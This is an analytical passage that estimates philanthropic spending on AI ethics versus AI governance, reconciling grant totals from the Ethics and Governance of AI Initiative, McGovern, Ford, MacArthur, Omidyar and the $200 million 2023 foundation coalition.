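Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) announced a $27 million fund to bring the humanities and social sciences into AI development. Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, committed $10 million each. The Knight Foundation committed $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta committed $1 million each.

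Later accounts give $26 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy uses that figure for 2017 to 2022, as does an independent evaluation, *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022). The evaluation lists the same amounts as the announcement but leaves out Pallotta, whose $1 million is exactly the difference between the two totals. He may never have paid, or the evaluators may have omitted him. They also credit Omidyar's $10 million to Luminate, another organisation he funded, so software that matches donors by name could count it twice.

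The Initiative awarded its 39 grantees $23,325,884, about 90% (own arithmetic) of the $26 million it raised. The rest presumably paid for staff, administration and the evaluation.

| Route | Awards | Amount | Share (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the MIT Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center | 5 | $14.48m | 62% |
| Grants to groups that the director or the two centres already knew | 29 | $8.09m | 35% |
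| Open contest on AI and the news | 7 | $0.75m | 3% |

Universities received 80% of the money, but Etulain and colleagues found that they used it for software, courses and conferences as well as research, and that much of the research wasn't about governing AI. Researchers from the two centres mapped how news and propaganda spread online. A group at the University of Regina studied why people believe fake news, and an institute in Rio de Janeiro built bots to detect other bots. Other grantees worked on governance without doing much research. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, campaigned against face surveillance, which Massachusetts later restricted. The clearest cases of governance research include New America's project on digital policy in China.

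The Initiative as a whole fits the middle band used for mixed grants, which counts 35% to 90% of funding as governance. That gives $8.2 million to $21.0 million for AI governance, with a central estimate of $14.6 million. Applying the same band again to estimate the research share gives $2.9 million to $18.9 million, with a central estimate of $9.1 million (own arithmetic). The true figure is probably below the central estimate because so many of the projects concerned misinformation. The evaluation's annexes describe each project and give the grant sizes, so a researcher could replace these bands with a project-by-project count.

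None of this money is in the estimate of $144 million for the largest named governance grants. Adding the middle figure would raise that estimate by 10%, but would have a much greater effect on the early years. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT* describes the first round of grants, in 2017. Even if only 35% of that $7.6 million was for governance, that is $2.7 million, compared with $2.1 million (own arithmetic) for all the named governance grants of 2015 to 2018 except OpenAI's. A researcher who looks only at safety funders will therefore miss what may have been the largest source of governance money in those years apart from the OpenAI grant.

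### Figures from MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar

Published accounts of MacArthur's and Ford's grants often combine them with other donors' money. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 to study how AI harms marginalised groups. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, it raised $3.7 million from MacArthur, Ford, the Kapor Center, Open Society and Rockefeller. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded to oppose bias in facial recognition and other AI, received at least $1.9 million from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, Sloan and Mozilla. If each organisation's five donors gave equal amounts, Ford and MacArthur each gave about $1.1 million in total to the two organisations (own arithmetic), though the real split could be very different.

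Ford mostly gives its AI grantees general support over several years. Counting these grants therefore requires estimating what share funds governance work and how much is spent each year, as with Open Philanthropy's grants to mixed institutes.

In 2023 the European AI & Society Fund listed the MacArthur Foundation among foundations that used the word "technology" for this work. MacArthur's *Technology in the Public Interest* now describes the programme as strengthening the governance of AI through research, policy and practice on evaluation, auditing and accountability, but gives no total. Sorting funders by programme name could put MacArthur under technology in 2023 and under AI governance today, even if the grants were similar.

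Omidyar's clearest figure is the $10 million for the Initiative. His organisations also fund scientific uses of AI and work on privacy and regulation, so a total for all their AI giving would need the same sorting as other mixed lists. In 2024 Omidyar Network took an ownership stake in the AI company Anthropic, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). The aim was to support the company's ethical commitments, but the stake is easy to exclude from the total because it is an investment.

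### Why McGovern's $66.4 million can't be counted whole

Unlike the other three, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation publishes a detailed list of its grants. *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023) gives the recipient, purpose and amount of each grant in the foundation's December 2023 round. Most of the money paid for using AI and data. The climate and health programmes alone received $20.4 million, or 31% of the round (own arithmetic), including a grant for forecasting renewable energy in Rajasthan. Another $450,000 went to emergency relief on Maui, unrelated to AI.

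The foundation described "more than $12 million" as support for responsible AI through policy and research. Its programme on AI and society contains 21 grants worth a little more than that in total, but a few of them also funded uses of AI, such as translation for refugees.

| What counts | Amount | Share of the round (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole round | $66.4m | 100% |
| Programme on AI and society | $13.1m | 20% |
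| Grants in that programme mainly about AI governance | $8.4m | 13% |
| Grants that are clearly for governance research | $2.0m | 3% |

The third row has eleven grants, including $1.5 million each to UNESCO and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Including two more grants, for technology policy and ethical technology in general, would raise the row's total to $9.6 million (own arithmetic). The last row includes only three of the eleven grants, to Brookings for research on non-discriminatory AI, to the OECD for an index to inform AI policy, and to CSET for a project on emerging technologies. Several of the other eight probably paid for some research too, so $2.0 million is a low figure.

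Filtering McGovern's grants by programme misses some relevant ones, as does filtering Open Philanthropy's by focus area. McGovern listed $250,000 to address algorithmic bias in housing under "Data as a Public Good", and $1 million for awareness and governance of AI and digital rights under journalism. Its programme on AI and society, however, includes $1 million for the AI Safety Fund, a joint effort with AI companies that supports the responsible development of the most advanced models. That grant is probably closer to technical safety than to ethics.

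McGovern announced the round on 20 December 2023, so the recipients can have spent very little of it by the end of that year.

### The $200 million pledge of November 2023

On 1 November 2023, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Open Society, announced a joint initiative with US Vice President Kamala Harris. All the announcements mention $200 million, but they differ on whether the foundations had already given it.

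Sources differ on whether the coalition's $200 million was existing or new funding. MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* says the foundations were "already investing" more than $200 million in the initiative's priorities, and Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* says the funders "have" invested $200 million in the field. But the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla joins philanthropic coalition, Vice President Harris to support public interest AI* (2023) describes the coalition as formed to invest $200 million. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) uses "have collectively committed", which could mean either, while its *ICYMI* calls the sum an "unprecedented" funding pledge.

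The $200 million was probably mostly or entirely money the foundations had already invested. Beasley (2023), in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, reported that the foundations had invested $200 million so far and hadn't announced how much more they would give. However, the opening of her article, which says the coalition "will invest at least $200 million", suggests future spending. The Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* supports the first interpretation, since it presents its examples as ongoing work that builds on years of investment.

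The $200 million pledge adds no certain amount to a count of grants because no amount of new money is documented. It has no starting date or breakdown by foundation, and it probably includes some grants already described here, such as Omidyar's $10 million and the money for DAIR. It also covers more than ethics, since one of its five priorities is using AI to improve people's lives. The other four are democracy and rights, workers, accountability, and international rules.

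A later coalition with many of the same members reports its funding in more detail. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year plan by ten foundations. According to The Marietta Times (2025), the partners first coordinated their own grants and planned to pool new money the following year. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million of pooled grants by recipient, amount and purpose. The other $10 million was for a future open call and had no recipients yet.

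Even with such a list, readers can easily confuse the pool's grants with its members' own. Humanity AI gave the Pulitzer Center $500,000 to help journalists report on AI. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* lists $1 million to the same organization for similar work. These are different grants, but in a record without a column for the donor, one could look like a correction of the other.

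### Ethics and governance under three definitions

How ethics funding compares with governance funding depends on how one classifies work on governing present harms, such as a study of whether yearly audits would reduce bias in lending. Under the narrow definition, each grant belongs to only one field, and this study counts as governance. Under the shared-border definition, it counts in both fields. The broad definition of ethics includes anything that funders call ethical, responsible or public-interest AI, including the use of AI for good causes.

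| Definition (own arithmetic) | Ethics | Governance | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $18m | $167m | Governance, about 9 to 1 |
| Shared border | $41m | $167m | Governance, about 4 to 1 |
| Broad | $355m | $167m | Ethics, about 2 to 1 |

The governance figure is the middle award estimate of $144 million plus $14.6 million from the Initiative and $8.4 million from McGovern. The narrow ethics figure covers the rest of the Initiative's grants ($8.7 million), funding for DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League, and McGovern's housing grant. It also includes $3 million that the Kavli Foundation committed in 2021 to two university centres on the ethics of science. The shared-border figure is the narrow ethics figure plus the Initiative's and McGovern's governance grants.

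The broad figure is the sum of the ten foundations' $200 million, $16 million that other donors gave to the Initiative, McGovern's whole 2023 round, another $40 million that McGovern committed in 2021, $3 million from Kavli, and $30 million from Knight for an institute on ethical technology at Georgetown. It excludes funding for DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League because most of their donors were among the ten.

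Ethics would fall behind if the comparison counted all the AI grants of Open Philanthropy and the three smaller safety funds, including those for technical research, which come to at least $419 million. But it would be equally fair to count all of Schwarzman's $188 million gift to Oxford, which would put ethics ahead again at $543 million (own arithmetic). Both totals are so broad that they have little to do with either field.

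The first two rows have a different weakness, which is that the search for governance grants was much more thorough than the search for ethics grants. The ten foundations' $200 million shows how much may be missing, since about $184 million of it is unaccounted for after removing known overlaps. If all of that was for ethics, the shared-border total would rise to $225 million. Any of it that also concerned governance would count on both sides, so ethics would lead only if that share was less than about 31% (own arithmetic). The share was probably larger, because accountability and international rules are two of the five priorities and the work on democracy includes governance frameworks. Governance therefore probably had more money on the shared-border definition, but by much less than 4 to 1.

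Excluding CSET again makes a large difference, reducing the governance figure from $167 million to $66 million (own arithmetic). The missing ethics grants could easily close the remaining gap between governance and ethics funding.

### Which side had more money

The argument that AI ethics was better funded than safety is based on the number and size of its donors. In July 2023 The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that much of philanthropy's AI giving was for ethical AI or technology for good, and it put commitments to ethical AI in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Ford, MacArthur and Open Society are far older than the safety funders and were already supporting civil rights groups that could work on AI. McAleese also expected ethics to be less neglected than safety. But the largest ethics sums are the hardest to use in an estimate, because the $200 million has no breakdown, most of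 McGovern's money paid for using AI, and Schwarzman's gift was mainly for the humanities.

Better-documented grants support the view that donors concerned with catastrophic risk dominated. Inside Philanthropy put Open Philanthropy's AI grants at $310 million by July 2023, about twelve times what the Initiative raised from all its donors. That figure includes technical research, so it overstates what Open Philanthropy spent on governance. Open Philanthropy's awards to CSET alone were more than four times everything the Initiative gave away, and about 27 times DAIR's initial funding (our arithmetic). Open Philanthropy could also launch a research centre on its own, while DAIR needed funding from five foundations.

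The European AI & Society Fund shared this second view. It wrote that a "flood of Silicon Valley money" into effective altruism had helped make extinction a theme of the AI debate, while its own grantees worked on small and insecure budgets. It gave no figure for this money. Its main example was the Future of Life Institute, which it described as largely funded by Elon Musk's foundation, although the institute received a $665 million cryptocurrency gift from another donor in 2021. The fund had an interest in this argument because it raises money for groups that compete with the institute for policymakers' attention. Its evidence on its grantees' finances is stronger because it came from the grantees themselves.

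For governance research alone, the named grants favour the second view. The earlier middle estimate is $84 million, nearly all of it from safety funders, compared with about $11 million from the Initiative and McGovern. The ethics funders would match the safety funders if a little over a third of the ten foundations' $200 million had paid for governance research (own arithmetic). That is possible, since the middle estimate of the Initiative's share is 39%. But the Initiative gave most of its money to universities, whereas the ten foundations also pay for advocacy and for helping workers influence how employers use AI, so their share was probably lower.
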